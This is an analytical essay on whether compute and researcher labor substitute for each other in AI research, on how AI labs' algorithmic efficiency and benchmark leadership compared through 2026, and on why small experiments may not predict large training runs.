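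Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, thinks these estimates are weak evidence about AI research and probably too pessimistic. Economists usually make them in settings where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two. Over that range, the curves in the table are hard to tell apart, and they only separate far outside it. Estimates over longer periods also tend to give higher values of σ, perhaps because firms eventually find new ways of working that suit the resources they have most of. A factory that suddenly has twice the workers may have little use for the extra ones this year, but it might reorganize around them within ten years.

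Davidson also argues that factory data capture the effect of more workers but not of better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The sample is small and the question hypothetical, but if the guess is even roughly right, differences in talent could easily hide the effect of a twofold difference in headcount between labs.

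Unlike factory machinery, compute also goes further as algorithms improve. If an efficiency gain halves the compute needed for a model of a given capability, a lab can run twice as many experiments on such models with the same chips. Researchers can also save compute by running smaller experiments or stopping unpromising ones early, options with no obvious equivalent in a washing-machine factory. Davidson finds it implausible that the maximum speed is below ten times today's, and somewhat implausible that it is below 30 times. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. His view of the maximum speed is a judgment based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low maximum without contradicting any data.

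### Eight orders of magnitude of compute

Greenblatt raised a different objection to strong complementarity in an online exchange with Davidson. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, when the image-recognition model AlexNet began the current era of deep learning, while the number of people working on frontier AI has grown by only three or four. If the two inputs were strong complements, such uneven growth should have made one of them nearly worthless at some point, and Greenblatt sees no sign that it did.

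Suppose that compute and labor matter equally today and that compute per researcher has grown about 30,000-fold since 2012. With ρ at −0.4, labor would have had a weight of less than 2% in 2012, and doubling the world's AI researchers would have raised research effort by only 1%, which is hard to believe. With ρ at −0.2, doubling them would have raised it by about 8%, which is low but not absurd. If the two inputs had mattered equally in 2012, adding compute would now do almost nothing for research, and labs would hardly be spending tens of billions of dollars a year on it.

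Davidson found this fairly convincing against the version of the model in which K is compute, and said it moved him further towards values of ρ above −0.2. But he replied that the argument is weaker if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, each using, say, 1% of the compute of the largest training run. A lab with 50 times the compute of its largest run could do 5,000 of these. If its compute and its largest run both grow tenfold, it can still do 5,000. Davidson guesses that the number has stayed level or fallen slightly over the past decade, while labor has grown about a hundredfold, or perhaps tenfold after allowing for duplication and lower average quality. A tenfold change is much easier to reconcile with labor and experiments being complements. Even at ρ = −0.4, it would lower labor's weight only from 50% to 28%. This version also explains why labs keep spending more on compute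 as it gets cheaper, because they need more of it every year to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

Greenblatt had also imagined a company with OpenAI's resources but staffed by aliens who think ten times more slowly than humans. The best of them are about as good as OpenAI's median technical employee. He thinks the company might progress about ten times more slowly than OpenAI. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of better and faster researchers to run out exactly at the level of OpenAI's current staff. Davidson called this probably the strongest argument against the near-frontier version. A defender of that version would have to claim that the aliens have no use for more compute because they can't write code fast enough to use what they have. Davidson doubts this, because even slow researchers could use extra chips to run everything at full size or to search automatically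 through many designs.

In a note defending a position he doesn't quite hold, Davidson argues that training runs have grown so much faster than the world's supply of AI chips that the world can now run far fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, and he sees no evidence that it has. This argument is reasonable, but many more people now work on AI, which may have made up for the loss, and the rate of algorithmic progress is too uncertain to rule out a moderate slowdown. The near-frontier version of the model also depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments, which is a separate empirical question.

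### Estimating σ from what labs buy

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ at AI labs directly. They collected data on DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese lab DeepSeek from 2023, in each case up to 2024. Their regressions use 27 observations, each covering one lab in one year. (The years they list add up to only 25.)

Since they couldn't observe research effort, they looked at how labs responded to prices. Compute has become far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A lab that can easily replace people with chips should have responded by buying much more compute per researcher, while a lab that can't should have changed its mix very little. If labs choose the cheapest mix for the research effort they want, the formula for F gives

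ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the cost of a researcher and r is the price of a unit of compute. The slope of compute per researcher against the relative price, with both in logarithms, is therefore an estimate of σ. Whitfill and Wu found a slope of 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. It means that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to compute, labs used about six times as much compute per researcher.

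They then repeated the exercise with near-frontier experiments in place of compute. If T is the compute that a lab uses for training, the number of experiments it can run is E = x · K/T. The factor x reflects how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If experiments at a thousandth of full size are informative enough, x is 1,000. An experiment becomes more expensive as T grows, which adds a term to the equation:

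ln(K/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, the value for perfect complements. If σ is 0, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

Much the same facts can make researchers and compute look like substitutes or complements, depending on how the price of compute is measured. Labs have shifted their spending from people towards compute. The price of a unit of compute has fallen relative to wages, so labs seem to have been switching to the cheaper input, as they would if the two were substitutes. But training runs have grown faster than chip prices have fallen, so the price of a near-frontier experiment has risen relative to wages. By that measure, labs spent a growing share on an input that was becoming more expensive, as they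 would if they couldn't replace it with more researchers.

Whitfill and Wu checked both estimates in several ways. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
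| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. A value below 1 means that compute and labor are complements, though 0.89 is not significantly below 1. The finding that they are substitutes therefore depends on how one measures the price of compute, although the paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout.

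The near-frontier estimate is more stable, but it is less precise than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for errors in the underlying data, its standard error rose from 0.18 to 0.42. A 95% interval would then reach slightly above 0.7, so this estimate can't rule out the manufacturing value Epoch started with. The standard errors are also unreliable because they depend on comparisons between only four labs.

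Whitfill and Wu don't commit to either model. They have better data for the raw-compute model, but if it were correct, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate, which fell from 2.58 to −0.10. This is good evidence that the raw-compute model leaves something out. It doesn't show that the other model is right, since a wrong model can easily still be wrong after a variable is added.

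### The missing data on research compute

A bigger problem is that neither regression contains independent data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated each lab's training compute from its released models, then assumed that research compute was one third of that for every lab in every year. They took this ratio from a press report on OpenAI's spending on research and training compute in 2024. They call research compute their coarsest variable.

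To see what this does, let q be the true ratio of research compute to training compute, so that K = q · T. Substituting this into the raw-compute equation gives

ln(T/L) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant − ln q

If q never changes, −ln q is a constant, and assuming the wrong value for q doesn't affect the estimate of σ. The regression gives each lab its own constant, so q can even differ between labs. This matters because the assumed value of one third is probably much too low. If final training runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, experiments used about nine times as much compute as those runs, which makes q about 27 times the assumed value.

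If q changes over time, however, the regression's constant term can't fully account for −ln q. If q tripled each time researchers became ten times as expensive relative to compute, the regression would understate σ by about 0.5. If q fell as researchers became relatively more expensive, the regression would overstate σ. But q would have had to fall by a factor of 38 for each tenfold increase in researchers' relative cost to turn a true σ of 1 into an estimate of 2.58, so drift alone probably doesn't explain the raw-compute result.

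The near-frontier equation is in more trouble. Substituting K = q · T gives

ln q + ln T − ln L = σ · ln(w/r) + (1 − σ) · ln T + constant

Subtracting ln T from both sides and rearranging (the constant changes sign, which doesn't matter) leaves

ln L = σ · ln T − σ · ln(w/r) + constant + ln q

With q fixed at one third, research compute drops out completely, leaving a regression of headcount on training compute and prices. The estimate of σ is the coefficient on the relative price with its sign reversed, so an estimate of −0.10 means that, for a given amount of training compute, labs did not employ noticeably fewer people when people were relatively expensive. This could be because researchers and compute are perfect complements, or because labs with plenty of investor money were competing for a small pool of researchers, which raised wages and headcount together. Whitfill and Wu use local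 wages to try to address the second possibility, but local wages predict the labs' relative prices much less well in the near-frontier model than in the raw-compute model.

Fixing q also fixes the number of near-frontier experiments. If K is always a third of T and x doesn't change, then E is x/3 for every lab in every year. The regression is meant to estimate how labs trade researchers against experiments, but it uses data in which the number of experiments never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that this could make the near-frontier estimate badly wrong.

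Taken literally, the assumption contradicts the result. If researchers and experiments were perfect complements and the number of experiments never changed, no lab would have had a reason to hire more researchers. Yet by Whitfill and Wu's own estimates, headcount at OpenAI and Anthropic grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2024. Either the labs were running more near-frontier experiments than the data reflect, or σ is above 0. The coefficient on ln T in the headcount equation could serve as a check, since it should also equal σ, but Whitfill and Wu report only the estimate based on prices. The near-frontier model accounts for 98% of the variation, against 86% for the raw-compute model, but this doesn't help decide between the two models because training compute appears on both sides of the near-frontier equation.

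Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. Later models have had to assume a value for σ or avoid the question. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. However, Tadepalli uses this value for how well AI can replace human thinking and leaves out experiments.

Other forecasts leave out either labor or experiment compute. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* considers a scenario in which labor alone drives progress, but notes that this overstates the case for a singularity if experiments also matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that progress depends on experiment compute alone. In that model, doubling a lab's researchers does not speed up progress, and halving the growth rate of compute halves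 the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI can complete.

In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor back in Cobb-Douglas form and find that their forecasts stay the same as long as labor and compute grow at similar rates. For the same reason, it is hard to tell how much each contributed over a decade in which labs steadily added both. Comparing labs with different mixes of the two would be more informative, if outsiders could measure the labs' inputs and progress well enough. Ho and Whitfill, like Cunningham and colleagues, would prefer to randomize compute budgets.

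## Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other labs: compute set against results

If outsiders could measure how good each lab's algorithms are, they could check whether labs with more compute have better ones. The usual method is to compare the compute used to train two equally capable models. If one lab needed 10^25 arithmetic operations to reach a score and another, in the same month, needed three times as many, the first lab's methods are three times as efficient.

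Josephson gives a well-documented example. The final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's run for Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on somewhat better chips. That elevenfold difference overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because its model came out five months later and the field improved in the meantime. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, five months account for a factor of about 2.6, which leaves a factor of about four. DeepSeek's model was also somewhat more capable.

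### Estimating a lab's efficiency from outside

Frontier labs now publish too little for this calculation. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scorecard of what AI developers disclose, gave companies an average of 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training compute was one of the areas where they disclosed least. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found that developers had not reported training compute for any model on a timeline of the leading ones. Outside researchers don't have a rough estimate for almost any of the models from the past year. Epoch AI has no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark or SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3.

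Epoch AI has estimates for a few models from 2025. The scores below come from its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The error column gives the 90% range corresponding to Epoch AI's confidence rating for each model.

| Model | Lab | Release | Training operations | Possible error, either way | Score |
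|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 10-fold | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 | SpaceXAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 31-fold | 146.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 3-fold | 140.7 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 31-fold | 150.0 |

GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored three points higher with less than a seventh of the compute. This would make OpenAI's methods more than seven times as efficient as SpaceXAI's. But if the errors in the two estimates are independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from almost 1,000 to 1 in OpenAI's favor to 17 to 1 in SpaceXAI's.

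Claude 3.7 Sonnet and gpt-oss-120b are a closer match, with scores about a point apart. Anthropic used nearly seven times as much compute, but its model came out more than five months earlier. After allowing for tenfold progress a year, OpenAI's advantage is about 2.4-fold, though the combined error is about 13-fold in either direction. A small model like gpt-oss-120b may also have learned from a larger one, whose training compute doesn't appear in the table.

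Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which republishes Epoch AI's data, explains that some of its compute estimates are inferred from models' benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to compare labs' efficiency, because an unusually efficient lab's good scores would produce a high estimate of its compute and make the lab look average.

A regression on many models can average out some of these errors. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to fit the equation

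Y = constant + β · log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

where Y is the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The period effect is progress that the whole field shares. The developer effect shows how much better a company's models do than their compute and release date would predict. Tenfold more compute raises Y by 0.79, which would lift a model from 50% to 69% on the exam. A company whose models beat the prediction by 0.79 on average therefore counts as ten times as efficient.

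By this measure, Microsoft was 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. Microsoft's result may be largely due to its small Phi models, which Epoch AI cites as an example of the benefits of machine-written training data. DeepSeek's result is hard to reconcile with its apparent advantage over Meta in chip-hours. Within the same company, after adjusting for release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th, so a comparison of one model from each lab may depend more on which models are chosen than on differences between the labs.

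Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the top models' performance to training compute. If that is right, a lab's best score mostly reflects how large a training run it was willing to pay for. But the share may be too high. In their data, the top model's training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI's estimate of GPT-4.5's training hardware implies growth of roughly 150- to 700-fold, if the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed. Overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would exaggerate the role of scale. It would also make the model look inefficient by OpenAI's standards, as it does in their regression.

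Even exact figures for final runs wouldn't show how much research a lab had done. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final run than for GPT-4.5's, while its spending on R&D compute rose steeply. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, mainly because of better post-training, the stage after a model has learned from large amounts of text. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods gave the same performance with a tenth of the initial training on text. It thinks OpenAI didn't apply them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, data or compute for the necessary experiments.

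Statements from the labs don't supply the missing data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, Steven Byrnes suspects that such figures count some gains twice. Suppose a lab's chips do useful work 60% of the time. When the lab adds more chips, communication between them cuts that share to 40%, and engineers then bring it back to 60%. The lab might record a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms, but its models need as many operations as before.

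### Who led, from 2023 to late 2026

Without figures for training compute, the only long public record is the models' scores. The table shows each lab's highest-scoring released model in Epoch AI's index on four dates. SpaceXAI released its earlier models under the name xAI.

| Lab | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | Mid-August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 126.2 (GPT-4) | 142.7 (o1) | 155.1 (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 161.7 (GPT-5.5 Pro) |
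| Google DeepMind | 116.9 (Gemini 1.0 Pro) | 135.2 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | 153.1 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 157.1 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) |
| Anthropic | 121.1 (Claude Instant) | 134.3 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 150.0 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 162.5 (Claude Fable 5) |
| Meta | 113.6 (Llama 2-70B) | 129.0 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 133.0 (Llama 4 Maverick) | 155.2 (Muse Spark 1.2) |
| SpaceXAI | no score | 130.8 (Grok-2) | 146.9 (Grok 4) | 156.2 (Grok 4.6) |

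GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and no model since has led for much more than three months. Between that release and mid-August 2026, OpenAI had the top model about 82% of the time and Anthropic 15%. DeepMind led for 39 days in total, in the spring and autumn of 2025, and Meta and SpaceXAI never led.

Counting days makes OpenAI look more dominant than it was, because a lead of half a point counts as much as a lead of ten. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, so one point represents less than a month of progress. The 90% interval for a recent model usually extends two or three points either way. In the table, Claude Fable 5 is 0.8 points ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, but an earlier version of the index had GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3.

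The lead changed again in the autumn. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reported scores of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By late October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) listed DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon at 166, tied with Fable 5.1, whose score had risen from 164. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, and DeepMind was closer to the top than at any time since February. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that those two newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI topped the index.

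Rankings differ between tests. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead in mathematics but three points behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Google seventh among labs in early September, behind Meta, SpaceXAI and two Chinese companies. Ten weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon just behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Google's rise from seventh place had much more to do with when it released a model than with any change in its chip supply. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx, a benchmark of economically valuable work, and called Gemini 4 Neon, another new Google model, much improved but "still overrated".

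### Predicted and observed leads

By the median estimates, OpenAI had about 10% more compute than DeepMind at the end of 2025. If researchers and compute have equal weights (an exponent of 0.5 each) and the two labs have equal staffs, OpenAI's algorithms should improve about 5% faster. Even if better algorithms caused the whole 14-point annual rise in the index, OpenAI would gain only 0.7 points a year on DeepMind, and the gap would take about four years to stand out from the errors in the two labs' scores. DeepMind's compute is also so uncertain that the same calculation could have OpenAI progressing 31% faster or 17% slower.

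Other labs had much less compute than OpenAI, so the predicted differences are larger. The next table uses the long-run version of the model, in which a lab with more compute keeps a constant lead, and assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. It converts gaps in the index to months at 14 points a year. This conversion treats a month of algorithmic progress as a month of overall progress, which is roughly fair for 2025 because, according to Epoch AI, capabilities were rising without much growth in training compute.

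| Rival | OpenAI's compute relative to rival's, end of 2025 | Predicted OpenAI lead, months | Observed, end of 2025 | Observed, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.10 | 0.5 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| Anthropic | 1.46 | 2.1 | 4.4 | −0.7 |
| Meta | 1.75 | 3.1 | 18.9 | 5.6 |
| SpaceXAI | 2.83 | 5.7 | 7.0 | 4.8 |

The prediction for SpaceXAI is surprisingly accurate, but it is a weak test because errors in the scores alone can shift an observed lead by two or three months. The end-of-2025 result therefore fits any exponent between about 0.4 and 0.9. The other rows fit worse. Anthropic went from four months behind OpenAI to slightly ahead in less than eight months. At the end of 2025, Meta had 60% more compute than SpaceXAI and was predicted to be over two months ahead of it, but Meta's best released model was about a year behind.

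At the end of 2025, the five labs ranked in the same order by score as by compute, except that Meta and SpaceXAI had swapped places. A match that close would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But it is weak evidence that more compute leads to better algorithms, because a lab with more chips can do larger training runs, which raise its scores even if its algorithms are no better. Causation can also run the other way, since good models attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic moved to secure more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly.

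The labs' rates of improvement are harder to explain by compute. From the end of 2024 to August 2026, SpaceXAI's best score rose by 25 points. OpenAI had 1.9 to 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI over the part of this period that the estimates cover. If progress followed the square root of compute, OpenAI would have gained about 35 to 43 points, and if it were proportional to compute, about 50 to 72. OpenAI gained 19, the least of the five labs, while Anthropic gained the most, 28. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring labs shrank from 14 points to 7.

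Some of this was rivals catching up with OpenAI, which released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024. Other labs adopted the approach over the following year, so OpenAI's small gain isn't evidence that it wasted its chips. But the record rules out a simple model in which each lab works alone and improves at a rate proportional to its compute, or even to the square root of its compute.

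### Timing, data and different goals

The dates of the compute estimates matter a lot because compute is growing so fast. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025, so its 10% lead over DeepMind equaled just over three weeks of growth. Its lead over SpaceXAI, which looks very large when measured in chips, equaled about eight months of growth.

Models also come out well after the research behind them. A model from December 2025 depends on experiments from earlier that year or before, when its lab had far fewer chips. At the end of 2024, DeepMind had slightly more chips than OpenAI, but it ranked second in the 2025 results. Meta had the third most chips of the five labs and ranked last.

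A lab's time in first place also depends on whether models are dated by announcement or release. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for the 16 days before that release. Dating o3 by its announcement would remove those days, about 40% of DeepMind's total time in first place, although the version OpenAI released may have differed from the one it announced. Some systems have no score on the index, including AI co-mathematician, an unreleased DeepMind system for mathematical research listed in Epoch AI's database.

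Labs also don't all try to maximize the same thing. DeepMind's best score in August 2026 came from a Flash model, part of its smaller and cheaper line, because DeepMind had not released a new Pro model since February. OpenAI's best score at the end of 2025 came from GPT-5.2 Pro, which uses extra compute on every answer. The standard GPT-5.2 scored 153.3, about the same as Gemini 3 Pro, so the measured gap between the two labs nearly disappears when we compare standard versions.

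Research that makes models cheaper to run barely affects a lab's top score either. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, at around 15% of the cost per task. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. Hong tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

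An outside estimate can also mistake better data for better algorithms. Byrnes and a critic of his essay disagreed about an old case, DeepMind's 2021 language model Gopher. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, Gopher matched two model families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, with about a tenth of the compute. The critic took this as evidence that efficiency can improve at least tenfold without copying from larger models or using data aimed at the test, although no method described in DeepMind's paper obviously explained the difference.

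Byrnes replied that DeepMind might have had better training text. Gopher's training data included a large collection of news and about 2.1 terabytes of books, roughly 20 times as much book text as in the public dataset used to train the other two model families. Byrnes presumed that the books came from Google's scanning project. He thought DeepMind might also have had undisclosed methods or better-tuned settings, and the exchange didn't settle the question.

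General progress in the field can't explain Gopher's advantage, since the less efficient models came out two years later. Cerebras-GPT even used a better balance between model size and training data that researchers worked out after Gopher. The remaining explanation is DeepMind's private data or know-how. Better data counts as algorithmic progress, but if the books made the difference, DeepMind's advantage came from its parent company's library, and neither the size of its research staff nor its experiment compute would have predicted it.

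Byrnes guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer design, have improved efficiency by at most about ten times in total. If so, a tenfold efficiency gap between two current labs would be very hard to explain by architecture alone, and data would be the first explanation to check.

### Two readings of DeepMind's record

DeepMind's parent company has the most AI chips in the world, but DeepMind has spent little time leading the field. Compute may matter less for research than people suppose, or DeepMind may never have had the large compute advantage people attribute to it.

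Google's whole fleet had about 2.9 times OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. If DeepMind had been able to use all of it, the model above implies that it should have been almost six months ahead of OpenAI. It was nearly two months behind, a shortfall of between seven and eight months. Using the median estimate of DeepMind's actual compute, it should have been about two weeks behind. That leaves a shortfall of just over a month, which is less than the error in the scores, so the second explanation is enough by itself, at least if the median is about right. At the top of the estimated range, DeepMind should have led by about two months, leaving a shortfall of almost four.

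Other labs provide better evidence that compute matters less than people suppose, and that a lab's position can change a good deal for other reasons. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 and caught up with OpenAI within six months. Meta had more chips than SpaceXAI, but nothing it released in 2025 came close to SpaceXAI's Grok 4.

However, they don't show that compute is unimportant. Anthropic's compute grew faster in 2025 than the other four labs' did, and Anthropic may have been closer to OpenAI in research compute than in total compute. Meta's frontier lab roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, and Meta's score rose by almost 20 points in the year to April 2026. The lab had also been reorganized, so it is hard to say how much the added compute contributed.

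Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, both rich in compute, developed modern Transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. This could be evidence that compute is essential, but both companies also employed many of the field's best researchers, so their record doesn't show how much was due to compute rather than talent. Comparing today's five large labs doesn't help much, because even SpaceXAI had more than a third of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025, and the comparison can't show how an equally talented lab would do with a tenth of OpenAI's compute.

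## Why small experiments may not stand in for large ones

Many methods become more or less helpful as training runs grow, so small experiments are less informative than large ones. For the compute of one full-sized training run, a lab could run a thousand experiments at a thousandth of the size. If those were as informative as large experiments, labs could do nearly all their research that way, and extra chips would add little.

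*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up figures to illustrate mixture of experts, a design in which each piece of text passes through only a few of a model's many sub-networks. In these figures, the older method needs 1.1 times as much compute to produce an equally good model at 10^20 operations, and 4 times as much at 10^25. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run at the smaller size takes eight chips about nine hours, and a run at the larger size takes 10,000 chips about a month.

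A lab that ran only the small test would probably drop the method, because a 10% saving is hard to tell from chance differences between runs. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei as saying that even the small gains labs regularly find are about 1.2x. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the old method has also had years of tuning. A hasty version of the new one could therefore easily perform worse.

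The lab could still discover that the method helps at large scale by testing it at several small sizes. If the saving grows by the same factor with each tenfold increase in compute, that factor is about 1.3. The method would then be slightly worse than the alternative at 10^19 operations and give a 1.4-fold saving at 10^21. Even if both results were off by 10%, in opposite directions, extending the trend would predict a 2.4-fold to 6.6-fold saving at 10^25, enough to justify a larger test. The small runs would use about 0.02% of the full run's compute.

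This works only if the trend continues for another four orders of magnitude, and one of the field's best-known extrapolations failed. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan used small runs to work out how a lab should split extra compute between a bigger model and more training text. For every tenfold increase in compute, their rule made the model about 5.4 times as large but the text only 1.9 times as long. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the later rule as correct and derives a formula for the compute it saves. The table compares these savings with those of the made-up method.

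| Operations in the training run | Saving from the made-up method | Saving from the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.85 | 1.0 |
| 10^20 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 10^21 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 10^22 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 10^23 | 2.4 | 7.3 |
| 10^25 | 4.0 | 46 |

A lab comparing the two rules at 10^19 operations would have seen no difference. Later researchers blamed Kaplan's error partly on the small size of the runs and partly on mistakes that a more careful small study could have avoided, such as not counting some of each model's parameters.

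### Where the extra benefit comes from

Some methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by the same factor at every scale, which shifts the whole curve of capability against training compute sideways. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that scale-dependent innovations make the curve steeper, so the factor they save grows with the size of the training run.

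*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) describes several reasons small experiments may not predict results at large scale. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, compares all the words in a passage at once, while its main predecessor, the LSTM, processes them one after another. The comparisons add a lot of overhead, which may outweigh their benefit in a small model, but they let a large training run use many chips efficiently. A mixture-of-experts model has to choose which sub-networks handle each word, and in a small model those sub-networks have little capacity to specialize. By contrast, layer normalization, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, already sped up the small networks of 2016, and labs still use it or a close relative.

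Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably depends on scale too. It reinforces successful attempts, so it has little to reinforce when a small model almost never solves a problem. Forethought considers this dependence on scale likely but finds no conclusive measurements of it.

Other methods lose their value as runs grow. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering training data helps at small scale, but that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. One likely reason is that a small run can train on only the best text, while a large run uses that text up and has to repeat it. The filtered-out text may then be more useful than another repetition.

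### How much past progress depended on scale

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain one innovation at a time. They trained small Transformers on web text, swapped modern components for older ones, and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same score. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate reductions would have given 21.7.

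They then trained both designs at a range of sizes, up to about 20 million parameters for LSTMs and 29 million for Transformers. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an older Nvidia chip. After subtracting the prediction error that no model can avoid, they fitted the rest to

error = A · C^(−α)

where C is training compute and A is a constant. They found an α of 0.093 for Transformers and 0.067 for LSTMs. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The Transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in its compute. Reversing four of the changes made to Transformers since 2017 barely altered the slope.

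Extending these curves to a typical large training run of 2023, about 10^22 operations, gives a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. These gains multiply, so Gundlach and colleagues compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the first two, which depend on scale, make up 88% of the total. At 10^16 operations, the total gain over the whole period might have been only 20-fold.

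This evidence for the limits of small experiments also comes from very small experiments, and Epoch AI objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. If the gap between the two slopes is up to 25% wider or narrower than measured, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve held fixed at 10^16 operations. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress across that range, so the broad conclusion is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

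The scale-dependent share may be higher than 88%. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2 at every scale, but Forethought cites estimates of 7 at 10^22 operations and 20 at 10^20, both from studies in which the saving grew with compute. Using 7 would raise the scale-dependent share to about 97% and bring the total within a factor of two of Ho's estimate, if the gains multiply.

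These experiments didn't test a rival explanation, better training data. Epoch AI finds it the more plausible cause of recent gains, because capabilities kept improving during a year when training compute grew little. The benefits of scale-dependent methods can't grow if the scale stays the same.

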